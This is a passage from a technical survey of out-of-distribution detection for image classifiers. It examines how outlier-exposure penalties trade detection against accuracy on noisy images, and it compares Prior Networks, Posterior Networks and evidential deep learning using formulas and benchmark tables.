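CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Suppose every noisy image has one certain label, so that its entropy is 0 and its distance from uniform is 0.9. Suppose also that $\mathcal{H}$ contains a classifier that gives ten equal probabilities for every image, which any ordinary network can do with zeros in its last layer. Then $\kappa = 0$ and $C = 0.8$. If training has brought the outlier penalty to its minimum, the theorem becomes

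$$\mathbb{E}_S\big[-\ln F_y(x)\big] \geq 0.8 - 2\, d_{\mathcal{H}}(S,N)$$

Cross-entropy is never negative, so this is empty once the discrepancy reaches 0.4.

A flexible network may well exceed that value. An ideal classifier would label every noisy cat correctly with full confidence and give flat predictions for trucks. It differs from a classifier that is flat everywhere by 0.9 on noisy images and by 0 on novel ones. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains both classifiers, the discrepancy is at least 0.9. Assuming a discrepancy below 0.4 therefore means assuming that no network of this design comes close to both classifying noisy images and detecting novel ones, which is most of what the theorem was meant to prove.

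Imperfect training also weakens the bound. If the classifier assigns 47% probability to each outlier's top class and divides the rest equally among the other nine classes, the middle term is about 0.8, and the bound is vacuous even when the discrepancy is zero.

Another limitation is that the theorem bounds cross-entropy, while the reported damage is to accuracy. A classifier that gives the correct class 19% and the other nine classes 9% each has a cross-entropy of 1.66, far above the bound, yet every label it chooses is correct. Flat predictions make errors more likely, because a small disturbance can change which class has the highest probability, but the theorem does not prove this.

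Zhang and colleagues anticipate the objection about the discrepancy. They reply that novel-class inputs can be anything outside the known classes, so some will closely resemble familiar images, and that detecting these is the core challenge of the field. Their appendix shows pairs of pictures from ImageNet benchmarks in which a novel-class image looks very much like a familiar one. The reply is partly valid for near-OOD detection, but the discrepancy is an average over whole distributions, and a few hard pairs do not make it small. In their own CIFAR experiments, the novel-class test images are house numbers, textures and scenes, which look little like noisy animals and vehicles. The theorem is best read as describing how the damage could arise, and experiments have to show that it does.

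### Why the energy penalty also flattens predictions

Lowering every logit equally would satisfy the energy penalty without flattening the prediction, but Zhang and colleagues argue that gradient descent takes a different route. For an outlier with an energy below the margin $m_{\text{out}}$, the gradient of the penalty is

$$\nabla_\theta \big(m_{\text{out}} - E(\tilde{x})\big)^2 = 2\,\big(m_{\text{out}} - E(\tilde{x})\big) \sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k(\tilde{x})\, \nabla_\theta f_k(\tilde{x})$$

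Each logit's gradient is weighted by that class's probability. Gradient descent therefore pushes hardest on the largest logit, and the gaps between logits shrink.

Suppose a two-class classifier gives an outlier logits of 10 for cat and 7 for dog, so that the prediction is 95% cat and the energy is −10.05, and training raises the energy to a margin of −5. The first step pushes the cat logit down about 20 times as hard as the dog logit. If training could move the two logits independently in very small steps, they would be about 4.34 and 4.27 when the energy reached −5, and the prediction would be 52% cat. Subtracting 5.05 from both logits would also raise the energy to −5, but would keep the prediction at 95% cat. In this simple model, the cat logit stays higher throughout, so the top class does not change.

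This is only a tendency, because in a real network the logits share most of their weights and the cross-entropy on familiar images opposes the penalty. The argument also describes what happens on outliers, so extending it to noisy images of cats again requires assuming that the network treats the two alike.

### The measured losses

Zhang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-10, a 40-layer network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 20 epochs with either the uniform penalty or the energy penalty. They also trained a Dirichlet Prior Network from scratch. Most of their experiments used ImageNet-RC, a reduced-resolution copy of ImageNet, as the source of outliers. They repeated these experiments with TIN-597, a set introduced by the OpenOOD team, and ran a larger test on 200 ImageNet classes with the other 800 as outliers. The noisy images are the ordinary test images with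 added Gaussian noise. FPR95 is an average over several sets of novel-class images.

| Familiar data and outliers | Training | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | Ordinary | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | Uniform penalty | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | Energy penalty | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC | Prior Network | 95.69% | 85.52% | 4.28% |
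| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | Uniform penalty | 95.94% | 80.51% | 11.60% |
| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | Energy penalty | 95.38% | 83.67% | 19.36% |
| CIFAR-10, TIN-597 | Prior Network | 94.39% | 79.23% | 17.27% |
| ImageNet-200, none | Ordinary | 85.15% | 74.84% | 58.23% |
| ImageNet-200, other 800 classes | Uniform penalty | 84.92% | 74.75% | 53.62% |
| ImageNet-200, other 800 classes | Energy penalty | 84.14% | 73.31% | 59.73% |
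| ImageNet-200, other 800 classes | Prior Network | 84.87% | 74.40% | 63.84% |

The rows without outliers use the maximum softmax probability as the detection score. On CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC, the uniform penalty cut the FPR95 from 42% to under 7% but lowered accuracy under noise by almost 15 points. That drop is well outside the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 3.9 points for the uniform penalty. Accuracy under noise also fell on CIFAR-100, from 56.0% to 45.5% with the uniform penalty and to 48.1% with the energy penalty.

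ImageNet-RC may exaggerate the conflict. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, several kinds of cat and various trucks, all of which overlap with CIFAR-10 classes. Zhang and colleagues state that outlier classes should not overlap with familiar ones, but their appendix describes ImageNet-RC as all 1,000 classes and all 1,281,167 images. Without a filter, the penalty would train the network to be unsure about some dogs and trucks, which would help explain a loss of accuracy on noisy images of dogs.

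The ImageNet-200 experiment avoids this problem because its outliers come from the other 800 ImageNet classes, and accuracy fell by at most about 1.5 points. But detection hardly improved, and energy fine-tuning made it worse, raising the energy score's FPR95 from 51.9% for the ordinary classifier to 59.7%. The accuracy losses may be small only because the penalties changed the network little.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the entropy of predictions on covariate-shifted images before and after energy fine-tuning. With ImageNet-RC as outliers, entropy rose from 0.11 to 1.05 on CIFAR-10 (maximum 2.30) and from 0.92 to 3.39 on CIFAR-100 (maximum 4.61), as the gradient argument predicts. With TIN-597 as outliers, entropy on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.11 to 0.14, but accuracy under noise still fell by almost four points, so flatter predictions cannot fully explain the drop.

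### How the damage depends on the penalty and the noise

If outlier training causes the loss, a weaker penalty should cause less of it. Zhang and colleagues varied the weight $\lambda$ of each penalty on CIFAR-10 and recorded the error rate on noisy images:

| Uniform penalty, weight | Error, noisy | FPR95 | Energy penalty, weight | Error, noisy | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% | 0 | 9.55% | 20.57% |
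| 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% | 0.0001 | 9.46% | 14.69% |
| 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% | 0.001 | 10.32% | 13.54% |
| 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% | 0.01 | 16.43% | 8.15% |
| 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% | 0.1 | 24.38% | 6.11% |

These error rates do not match the main results, where the ordinary classifier has an error of 12.65% under noise, so only the trend within each column is informative. The trend supports a conflict between detection and accuracy, but its steepness varies. The smallest uniform penalty gives nearly all of the detection benefit and raises error by about four points. A weight a thousand times larger raises error by five more points and lowers FPR95 by less than three more. With the energy penalty, a weight of 0.001 lowers FPR95 by seven points and reduces accuracy by less than one point. On noisy data, users of these methods could recover much of the lost accuracy by choosing a smaller weight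 than the standard 0.5 or 0.1.

The type of corruption matters even more. Zhang and colleagues tested 15 types from CIFAR-10-C, a standard collection of corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With ImageNet-RC as outliers, the uniform penalty raised the average error from 23.6% to 32.4%, and the energy penalty raised it to 31.7%. The uniform penalty raised the error from 42% to 82% under glass blur, which distorts a picture as frosted glass would. It raised the error only from 5.1% to 5.8% under changed brightness, and lowered it slightly, from 18.2% to 17.0%, under changed contrast.

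Energy fine-tuning with TIN-597 did less damage than with ImageNet-RC on most types of corruption, but far more on JPEG compression. The ordinary classifier has an error of 18.6% on compressed images. Fine-tuning raised this to 22.7% with ImageNet-RC and 51.3% with TIN-597. On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning with TIN-597 raised the error on compressed images from 44.9% to 73.3%. A likely reason, though the experiments do not test it, is that the TIN-597 images carry compression artefacts that the CIFAR images lack. The network could then use the artefacts to recognise outliers and become uncertain about any compressed image. Hendrycks and colleagues saw something similar when a network memorised the noise pattern of artificial outliers.

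This fits the idea behind the theorem that the damage depends on how similarly the network responds to the outliers and the shifted images. It also suggests that part of the conflict comes from accidental properties of the outlier set, which a better choice of outliers could remove.

### SCONE and the attempt to balance both aims

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023) had already described this conflict in a different setting in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. They assume that a deployed classifier receives a stream of unlabelled images, which they call wild data. The stream mixes familiar, covariate-shifted and novel images, with no record of which is which. An earlier method, WOODS, uses wild data to train a detector that flags images with energy above zero. It raises the energy of as many wild images as possible above zero while keeping labelled familiar images below it. If cats are a familiar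 class and trucks are a novel one, WOODS trains the detector to flag noisy cat images in the wild data as well as the trucks.

SCONE adds a margin. It requires labelled familiar images to have an energy below a negative number $\eta$, not merely below zero:

$$\min_\theta \; \Pr_{\text{wild}}\big[E(\tilde{x}) \leq 0\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{\text{ID}}\big[E(x) \geq \eta\big] \leq \alpha, \quad \Pr_{\text{ID}}\big[\text{wrong label}\big] \leq \tau$$

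Bai and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05 and replace the counts with smooth functions during training. A low energy requires at least one large logit, so the margin forces the network to classify familiar images with very high confidence. Noisy versions that lie close to these images in the network's internal representation should then also keep large logits.

A proposition makes this precise for two classes. Let $g(x)$ be the difference between the two logits, and set the logits themselves to $g/2$ and $-g/2$. Assume that $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance in the internal representation, and that every noisy image lies within $\delta$ of a familiar image with the same label. If every familiar image has the correct label and an energy below $\eta$, and

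$$\eta < -\ln 2 - \tfrac{1}{2} L\delta,$$

then the classifier labels every noisy image correctly and accepts it as familiar. The reason is that such a low energy forces $|g|$ above $L\delta$ on familiar images, and moving a distance $\delta$ cannot change its sign. The half of the result about acceptance is trivial, however. With logits $g/2$ and $-g/2$, the energy is at most $-\ln 2$ for any input at all, so this detector would accept every truck too. The proposition explains why a margin helps classification and gives no guarantee about detection.

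In the main experiment, half the pool consisted of noisy CIFAR-10 images and a tenth of house numbers. Without a margin, accuracy under noise was 52.8% and the FPR95 was 2.1%. Adding a margin improved accuracy but worsened detection, giving 58.5% and 3.2% with $\eta = -2$, and 84.7% and 10.9% with $\eta = -10$. Larger margins raised the FPR95 to 19% without improving accuracy further. The version with $\eta = -10$ still beat the ordinary classifier, which had an accuracy of 75.1% under noise and an FPR95 of 35.6% with the energy score. Part of this advantage arose because the pool contained the same kinds of noise and novel images as the test sets, which made the test easier. The advantage also depends on the type of novel image. With scenes in place of house numbers, SCONE's FPR95 was 37.6%, hardly better than the ordinary classifier's 40.1%.

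When the pool contained no noisy images, WOODS and SCONE greatly improved detection without losing accuracy. Their FPR95 was below 2%, and their accuracies under noise were 76.4% and 76.5%, slightly above the ordinary classifier's 75.1%. House numbers look nothing like animals and vehicles, so the network could apparently learn to reject them without becoming unsure about noisy images of cats. When noisy images made up half the pool, the accuracy of WOODS fell to 52.8%. The uniform penalty and the energy penalty did even worse, with accuracies of 37.6% and 20.7%, because they treated every noisy image in the pool as an outlier.

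Zhang and colleagues found that SCONE also lost accuracy, scoring 78.8% under noise on CIFAR-10 with ImageNet-RC. To put all methods on an equal footing, they gave it no covariate-shifted images. This makes the comparison a fair test of the conflict between detection and classification, but not of SCONE, which was built to use such images. *Temp-SCONE* (2025) later extended SCONE to data that change over time and used the original as its main baseline.

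### Later evidence for and against the conflict

The clearest independent confirmation comes from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, from scratch on CIFAR-10, both in the ordinary way and with the uniform penalty using TIN-597 as outliers, three times with each method. The penalty improved detection on most sets of novel images, though not on handwritten digits. It lowered accuracy by more than 10% on covariate-shifted images and noticeably on clean images.

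Besides the artificially corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, Li and colleagues tested on STL-10 and CINIC-10, which show the CIFAR-10 classes in pictures from other sources. Both draw on ImageNet, as does TIN-597, so a network that had learned to treat the look of ImageNet pictures as a sign of an outlier would do badly on them. The result confirms that outlier training can harm classification on natural images as well as noisy ones, but it does not show how much of the harm would remain if the outliers came from an unrelated source.

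Some post-hoc methods, such as ASH, alter the network's internal activations, which could in principle disturb classification too. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compared several such methods on CIFAR-10-C and found that on average they preserved the unmodified network's accuracy. One variant of the paper's own method gained much accuracy on some corruptions, such as changed contrast, and lost as much on others. Better detection therefore does not have to reduce accuracy, and the losses in the experiments of Zhang, Li and their colleagues come from the outlier penalty's effect on the weights.

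*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some covariate shifts make the classification task itself ill-posed, and that a model should reject such inputs. On that view, some of the lost accuracy would not matter, because a detector should flag the worst images before anyone relies on their labels. This does not justify the losses on CIFAR-10, because the ordinary classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly.

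A related conflict appears even without outlier training. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) studied neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to represent all images of a class by nearly the same internal features. In a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, layers with stronger collapse were better for detection (correlation 0.77) and worse for generalisation (correlation −0.60), meaning how well a new classifier can learn new classes from the network's features. Zhang and colleagues use "generalisation" in a different sense, so this result supports the dilemma with noisy images only indirectly. Harun and colleagues concluded that one set of features cannot serve both aims well, and trained separate layers, one with strong collapse for detection and one with weak collapse for transfer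 to new classes.

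## Networks that output a Dirichlet, and where their precision comes from

Cross-entropy training on labels determines only the mean of a Dirichlet, so a network that outputs a Dirichlet must get the precision from another source. Researchers have tried hand-set targets, an extra penalty on the logits, and the density of the training data. Each choice also affects the mean on unfamiliar images, and therefore the conflict between detection and classification.

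### Hand-set targets

In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales chose in advance the Dirichlet that each training image should receive. Write $\alpha(x)$ for the parameters that the network outputs and $\beta^{(y)}$ for the target of class $y$. The loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\beta^{(y)}) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\big[\text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(\alpha(\tilde{x}))\big)\big]$$

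The target for a familiar image has a high precision, set by hand, and a mean that puts almost all the probability on the correct class. The other classes keep a little probability, because giving them none would make the target infinitely sharp, and gradient descent fits such a target badly. The target for an outlier is the flat Dirichlet, which has precision $K$ and mean $1/K$ for every class. A Prior Network therefore learns flat predictions on outliers, as a classifier with the uniform penalty does.

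Detection was clearly better than with an ordinary network. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, differential entropy reached an AUROC of 98.5% on house numbers, against 90.8% for the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction. The scores were 94.6% against 91.4% on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, and 94.6% against 88.7% on TinyImageNet, a set of small pictures from 200 ImageNet classes. The classification error rose slightly, from 8.0% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 0.4% to 0.6% on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits.

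The precision contributed little to this. The Prior Network's maximum class probability, which depends only on the mean, had AUROCs of 98.1%, 94.4% and 94.3% on the same three sets. In the experiment with clouds of artificial points, the entropy of the prediction and the differential entropy differed only when the clouds overlapped. A detector can use the mean once training has made it flat on outliers.

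### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Overlapping classes also expose a fault in the loss. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, traced it to the order of the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is not symmetric. The original "forward" loss puts the target first and the network's output second.

Suppose that the cat-and-dog classifier is trained with targets of (101, 1) for cat and (1, 101) for dog, and that annotators call a certain kind of blurred animal a cat half the time. The network then sees two contradictory targets for the same kind of picture. If $p_c$ is the share of pictures with label $c$, setting the derivative of the average forward loss to zero gives

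$$\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(\alpha_0) = \sum_c p_c \big[\psi(\beta_k^{(c)}) - \psi(\beta_0^{(c)})\big]$$

where $\beta_0^{(c)}$ is the precision of the target. For the blurred animal the solution is about (0.21, 0.21). The forward divergence imposes a heavy penalty wherever the target has density and the output has almost none. The best output must therefore cover both ends of the range at once, and a Dirichlet can do so only with parameters below 1.

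The reverse loss puts the output first. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is linear in its parameters, apart from a constant, so averaging over the labels now averages the parameters:

$$\sum_c p_c\, \text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\alpha) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(\beta^{(c)})\big) = \text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\alpha) \,\|\, \text{Dir}(\bar\beta)\big) + \text{const}, \qquad \bar\beta = \sum_c p_c\, \beta^{(c)}$$

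| Picture | Labels | Best output, forward loss | Best output, reverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | Always cat | (101, 1) | (101, 1) |
| Blurred animal | Half cat, half dog | (0.21, 0.21) | (51, 51) |
| Truck, as an outlier | None | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

Under the forward loss, the blurred animal has a precision of 0.42, lower than the truck's 2. Its mutual information is 0.46 nats, against 0.19 for the truck, so a detector using this score would flag the animal first. Differential entropy is −1.9 for the animal and 0 for the truck, so a detector using that score would flag the truck first. The two scores disagree in the same way on the noisy handwritten digits of 2018. The forward loss is a plausible cause of that disagreement, since heavy noise makes digits ambiguous.

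Malinin and Gales tested both losses on overlapping clouds of points. With the forward loss, mutual information was higher along the boundaries between classes than far from the data. With the reverse loss, it was low throughout the training region and high outside it. They then trained VGG-16 networks, an older image architecture, on standard datasets. The outliers were CIFAR-100 images for the CIFAR-10 networks and TinyImageNet images for the CIFAR-100 networks. The AUROC values in the table use mutual information as the score.

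| Measure | Ordinary network | Ensemble of five | Forward loss | Reverse loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, error | 8.0% | 6.6% | 14.7% | 7.5% |
| CIFAR-10 against house numbers, AUROC | – | 89.5% | 97.8% | 98.2% |
| CIFAR-10 against LSUN, AUROC | – | 93.2% | 91.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100, error | 30.4% | 26.9% | – | 28.1% |
| CIFAR-100 against house numbers, AUROC | – | 78.9% | – | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, AUROC | – | 76.5% | – | 57.8% |

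The forward loss had an error of 14.7% here because Malinin and Gales left out the extra cross-entropy term that it needs for competitive accuracy. The reverse loss does not need this term. On familiar images, it is roughly a multiple of ordinary cross-entropy plus terms that drive the precision towards its target.

The repaired version fails in the last row of the table, where the network trained on CIFAR-100 could hardly distinguish CIFAR-10 pictures from familiar ones. An ensemble trained without outliers did much better. Malinin and Gales attribute this to both the classifier and the choice of outliers. Reversing the divergence corrects the target for ambiguous familiar images, but the network still learns about unfamiliar ones only from the outlier set. The outlier target is also unchanged, so training still pulls the mean towards uniform, and Zhang and colleagues later found that a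 Prior Network lost accuracy on noisy images.

### A separate term for the precision

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, argued that the reverse loss still makes ambiguous familiar images look like outliers. With three classes and a precision of 102, an evenly ambiguous image has parameters of (34, 34, 34) and a mutual information of 0.0097 nats, compared with 0.0008 nats for a confident prediction with the same precision.

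This is a weak point about the targets, because the flat Dirichlet for outliers has a mutual information of 0.265 nats, 27 times that of the ambiguous image. A network that met its targets would separate the two easily. The better evidence is that trained networks miss their targets. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with the reverse loss, the misclassified image had a lower precision than the correctly classified one in 88.7% of pairs, although the loss sets the same target precision for both.

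Their remedy gives the precision its own term. With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the sigmoid function, the losses for a familiar image and an outlier are

$$L_{\text{in}} = -\log F_y(x) - \frac{\lambda_{\text{in}}}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma(f_k(x)), \qquad L_{\text{out}} = L_{\text{uniform}}(\tilde{x}) - \frac{\lambda_{\text{out}}}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \sigma(f_k(\tilde{x}))$$

Cross-entropy sets the mean, and the sigmoid term moves the logits up or down. Rewarding the precision $\sum_k e^{f_k}$ directly fails because the precision has no upper limit. The logits grow until cross-entropy no longer matters, and in practice the training loss overflows. The sigmoid flattens beyond logits of about ±5, so cross-entropy dominates training there.

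The weight $\lambda_{\text{in}}$ is 0.5, which rewards high logits on familiar images. The weight $\lambda_{\text{out}}$ is $1/K - 0.5$, or −0.4 for ten classes, which is negative and so pushes the logits of outliers below zero and their Dirichlet parameters below 1. With three classes, an outlier's parameters might be (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Nandy and colleagues call this a sharp, multi-modal distribution, because its density is concentrated equally at the three corners of the triangle. Its mutual information is 0.84 nats, more than three times that of the flat Dirichlet. Its differential entropy is −13.0, which would make an outlier look extremely familiar. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, differential entropy had an AUROC of 6% on TinyImageNet.

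The mean on outliers, however, is still trained towards uniform. The first part of $L_{\text{out}}$ is the uniform penalty of Hendrycks and colleagues, and with both weights at zero the whole objective reduces to theirs. The penalty's gradient with respect to logit $k$ is $F_k - 1/K$. For a truck with logits of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, this is 0.45 for cat and −0.45 for dog, so training lowers the cat logit and raises the dog logit by the same amount. With $\lambda_{\text{out}} = -0.4$, the second part, the sigmoid term, lowers both logits, but its gradients are only 0.004 for cat and 0.039 for dog. The uniform penalty therefore dominates until the prediction is nearly fifty-fifty. After that its gradient vanishes, and the sigmoid term lowers both logits equally.

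This loss has separate terms for the mean and the precision, but training for detection still changes the mean that classification depends on.

Nandy and colleagues compared the methods on VGG-16. For detection, they used mutual information with the two Dirichlet methods and maximum class probability with the others. They measured accuracy on clean test images.

| Measure | Ordinary | Uniform penalty | Reverse loss | Precision term |
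|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 94.1% | 94.2% | 90.6% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, AUROC | 88.9% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 72.3% | 71.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet, AUROC | 68.8% | 89.5% | 83.8% | 94.5% |
| TinyImageNet, accuracy | 62.5% | 59.8% | 60.5% | 59.4% |
| TinyImageNet against textures, AUROC | 70.9% | 95.8% | 91.2% | 98.7% |

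The precision term clearly helps on CIFAR-100. The same network's maximum class probability reached an AUROC of only 89.2% there, about the level of the uniform penalty, so the extra five points come from the precision. On CIFAR-10, mutual information and maximum probability both reached 99.0%. Most of the gain on CIFAR-100 came from rewarding high logits on familiar images. With that reward and no sigmoid term on outliers, AUROC was 93.6%, so the multi-modal shape that motivated the method accounts for only about one point.

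For TinyImageNet, Nandy and colleagues used as outliers 25,000 images drawn at random from ImageNet, which contains TinyImageNet's own 200 classes. Some outliers therefore probably showed familiar classes, which may explain why accuracy fell by about three points. They also treated STL-10 as novel data for the CIFAR-10 classifier, and their method raised AUROC on it from 75.9% to 85.3%. But STL-10 mostly shows CIFAR-10 classes, so a higher AUROC means that the detector rejects more images that the classifier should label. This overlap in classes is also why Li and colleagues could use STL-10 as covariate-shifted data.

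Nandy and colleagues also tested a simpler detector, a two-way classifier trained to tell CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. It matched their method on TinyImageNet, at 99.0%, and beat it on STL-10. When they exchanged the roles of the two datasets, its score on TinyImageNet fell to 84.8%, ten points below their method's.

### Precision from the density of the training data

Any method that learns precision from outliers leaves it unconstrained on images unlike both the familiar data and the outliers. Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, argued that no outlier set can represent every input a network might receive, and that a Prior Network can give a new kind of input arbitrarily high precision. They trained one on MNIST with pictures of clothing as outliers. It detected clothing perfectly but was much worse at detecting Japanese characters.

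Their Posterior Network needs no outliers. An encoder, the main body of the network, turns an image into a short list of features $z$. For each class, a normalising flow then estimates how densely the training images of that class fill the region around $z$. A normalising flow is a flexible probability density built by reshaping a simple one, and it always integrates to one. The Dirichlet parameters are

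$$\alpha_k = 1 + N_k\, p(z \mid k)$$

where $N_k$ is the number of training images of class $k$. This is the Bayesian update for labels with a prior count of 1 for each class, and the product $N_k\, p(z \mid k)$ stands in for the number of labels seen near $z$. Summing over the classes gives a precision of $K + N p(z)$, with $N$ the total number of training images and $p(z)$ the overall density. The mean is

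$$\bar\mu_k = \frac{1 + N\, p(k \mid z)\, p(z)}{K + N\, p(z)}$$

The mean approaches $p(k \mid z)$, the class probabilities implied by the data, where the density is high, and approaches $1/K$ where the density is close to zero.

With 1,000 training images each of cats and dogs, a clear image of a cat might fall where the cat density is 0.05 and the dog density is 0.0005. Its parameters are then (51, 1.5), which give a precision of 52.5 and a 97% probability of cat. If noise moves the image to a place where both densities are a hundred times lower, the parameters become (1.5, 1.005) and the probability of cat falls to 60%. The label is still right because the prior adds the same amount to every class and cannot change which one ranks first. Low precision therefore does not reduce accuracy as long as noise lowers the densities without reversing their order.

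The loss for a labelled image is the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet, minus a small multiple of its differential entropy:

$$L = \psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y) - \lambda\, h(\alpha), \qquad \psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y) \approx -\ln\bar\mu_y + \frac{1-\bar\mu_y}{2\alpha_y}$$

Malinin and Gales's approximation for large parameters shows how this differs from ordinary cross-entropy. The second term shrinks as $\alpha_y$ grows, so higher precision lowers the loss even when the mean stays the same. Precision cannot rise everywhere, though, because each density integrates to one, so raising the density around the training features lowers it elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues set $\lambda$ to $10^{-5}$ and found that its value mattered little.

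They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUC-PR), where "precision" means the share of selected items that are correct and is unrelated to Dirichlet precision. AUC-PR depends on the proportions of familiar and novel images in the test, so it is not comparable with AUROC. On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, the Posterior Network classified 84.9% of test images correctly and had an AUC-PR of 77.7% against house numbers when scored by Dirichlet precision. Monte Carlo dropout had 82.8% and 53.6%. A Prior Network with the reverse loss had only 64.8% and 49.4%, but it was severely handicapped by receiving random noise as its outliers. Scoring by maximum class probability instead gave the Posterior Network a slightly higher AUC-PR of 80.2%. Under the 15 standard corruptions, the Posterior Network's average Dirichlet precision fell further than the other models' as the damage grew,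 while its accuracy stayed high.

### One density and a separate softmax

The successor brings the class prediction and the precision apart. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, replaced the separate densities for each class with a single one and took the class probabilities from an ordinary softmax layer:

$$\alpha_k = 1 + n(z)\, F_k(z), \qquad n(z) = N_H\, p(z)$$

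The constant $N_H$ is the total amount of evidence that the density spreads over the feature space. The class with the highest softmax probability always has the highest mean, however low the density, so with the weights fixed, the precision can flatten a prediction but cannot change its label.

Charpentier and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions on the encoder and the density, $n(z)$ falls to zero as almost any input is scaled up without limit. Hein and colleagues showed that ordinary ReLU networks become fully confident in the same situation. On CIFAR-10, the new network had an accuracy of 87.9% and, with precision as the score, an AUC-PR of 77.8% against house numbers, compared with 88.0% and 79.2% for the older Posterior Network. A Prior Network that had seen house numbers in training reached 99.9% on them but only 59.6% on photographs of faces, where the new network had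 76.9%.

Estimating density over learned features also limits what the network can detect. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained to classify shapes will probably miss a change of colour if its features have lost all colour information. This is desirable when a familiar object has an unusual colour, but the network may also miss a novel object that differs from the known classes only in ways the features ignore.

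### Training the density and the classifier together

The formulas keep prediction and precision apart, but both start from the same encoder. In joint training, the gradient that improves the density also changes the features that the classifier uses. The alternative is to train a classifier first, freeze it and fit only the density. Charpentier and colleagues compared the options for the original Posterior Network on Sensorless Drive, a table of 49 measurements per example, with some classes held out as novel:

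| Version | Accuracy | Detection, AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| Joint training with ordinary cross-entropy | 96.6% | 82.6% |
| Density fitted to a finished encoder, with normalised features | 98.4% | 71.8% |
| Density fitted to a finished encoder, without normalised features | 15.1% | 56.7% |
| No density estimate | 55.4% | 31.2% |

Joint training improved detection by 17 points over the better of the two frozen versions and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. Training with cross-entropy alone produces features that a last layer can separate by class, but it does not encourage them to form regions that a density can fit. In the version without normalisation, features probably fell where the flow had almost no density. Every Dirichlet parameter is then close to 1, and the class-specific densities are of little use for predicting a label. As a compromise, the Natural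 Posterior Network trains everything jointly but also fits the density alone before and after joint training.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) revisited the question with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, testing the Natural Posterior Network and a second method based on Gaussian processes. Joint training again did better on most measures. So did using different learning rates for the encoder and the uncertainty component, which suggests that a single learning rate does not suit both.

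The same study found a conflict between detection and classification even when training included no outliers. A classifier can discard any detail that its labels do not require, and may then map a novel image to the same features as a familiar one, a problem called feature collapse. A bi-Lipschitz constraint counters this by forcing different inputs to have different features, within fixed limits. The constraint kept or improved detection on simple tasks such as MNIST, but lowered accuracy on covariate-shifted images. Charpentier and colleagues explain this with coloured digits: a network forced to encode colour can come to rely on it, and then makes mistakes when the colours change. Forcing a network to encode differences between inputs can therefore harm classification, as an outlier penalty can.

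### Evidential deep learning

*Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) derives a Dirichlet output from subjective logic, which treats a prediction as an opinion backed by some amount of evidence. The network outputs non-negative evidence $e_k$ for each class, and the parameters are $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) describes the evidence as pseudo-counts of support for each class. The leftover uncertainty, called vacuity, is $u = K/\alpha_0$. It is 1 when there is no evidence and falls towards zero as evidence accumulates. For example, evidence of 8 for cat and 0 for dog gives parameters of (9, 1), a 90% probability of cat and a vacuity of 0.2.

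One form of the loss, also used by the Posterior Network, is $\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_y)$, which rewards evidence for the correct class. Evidential models add a regulariser that discourages evidence for the wrong classes. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) calls such regularisers heuristic. Evidential models normally train without outliers and have no normalised density, so high vacuity on an outlier such as a truck depends on how the network happens to generalise. One later variant uses a second network to generate noisy samples that serve as outliers.

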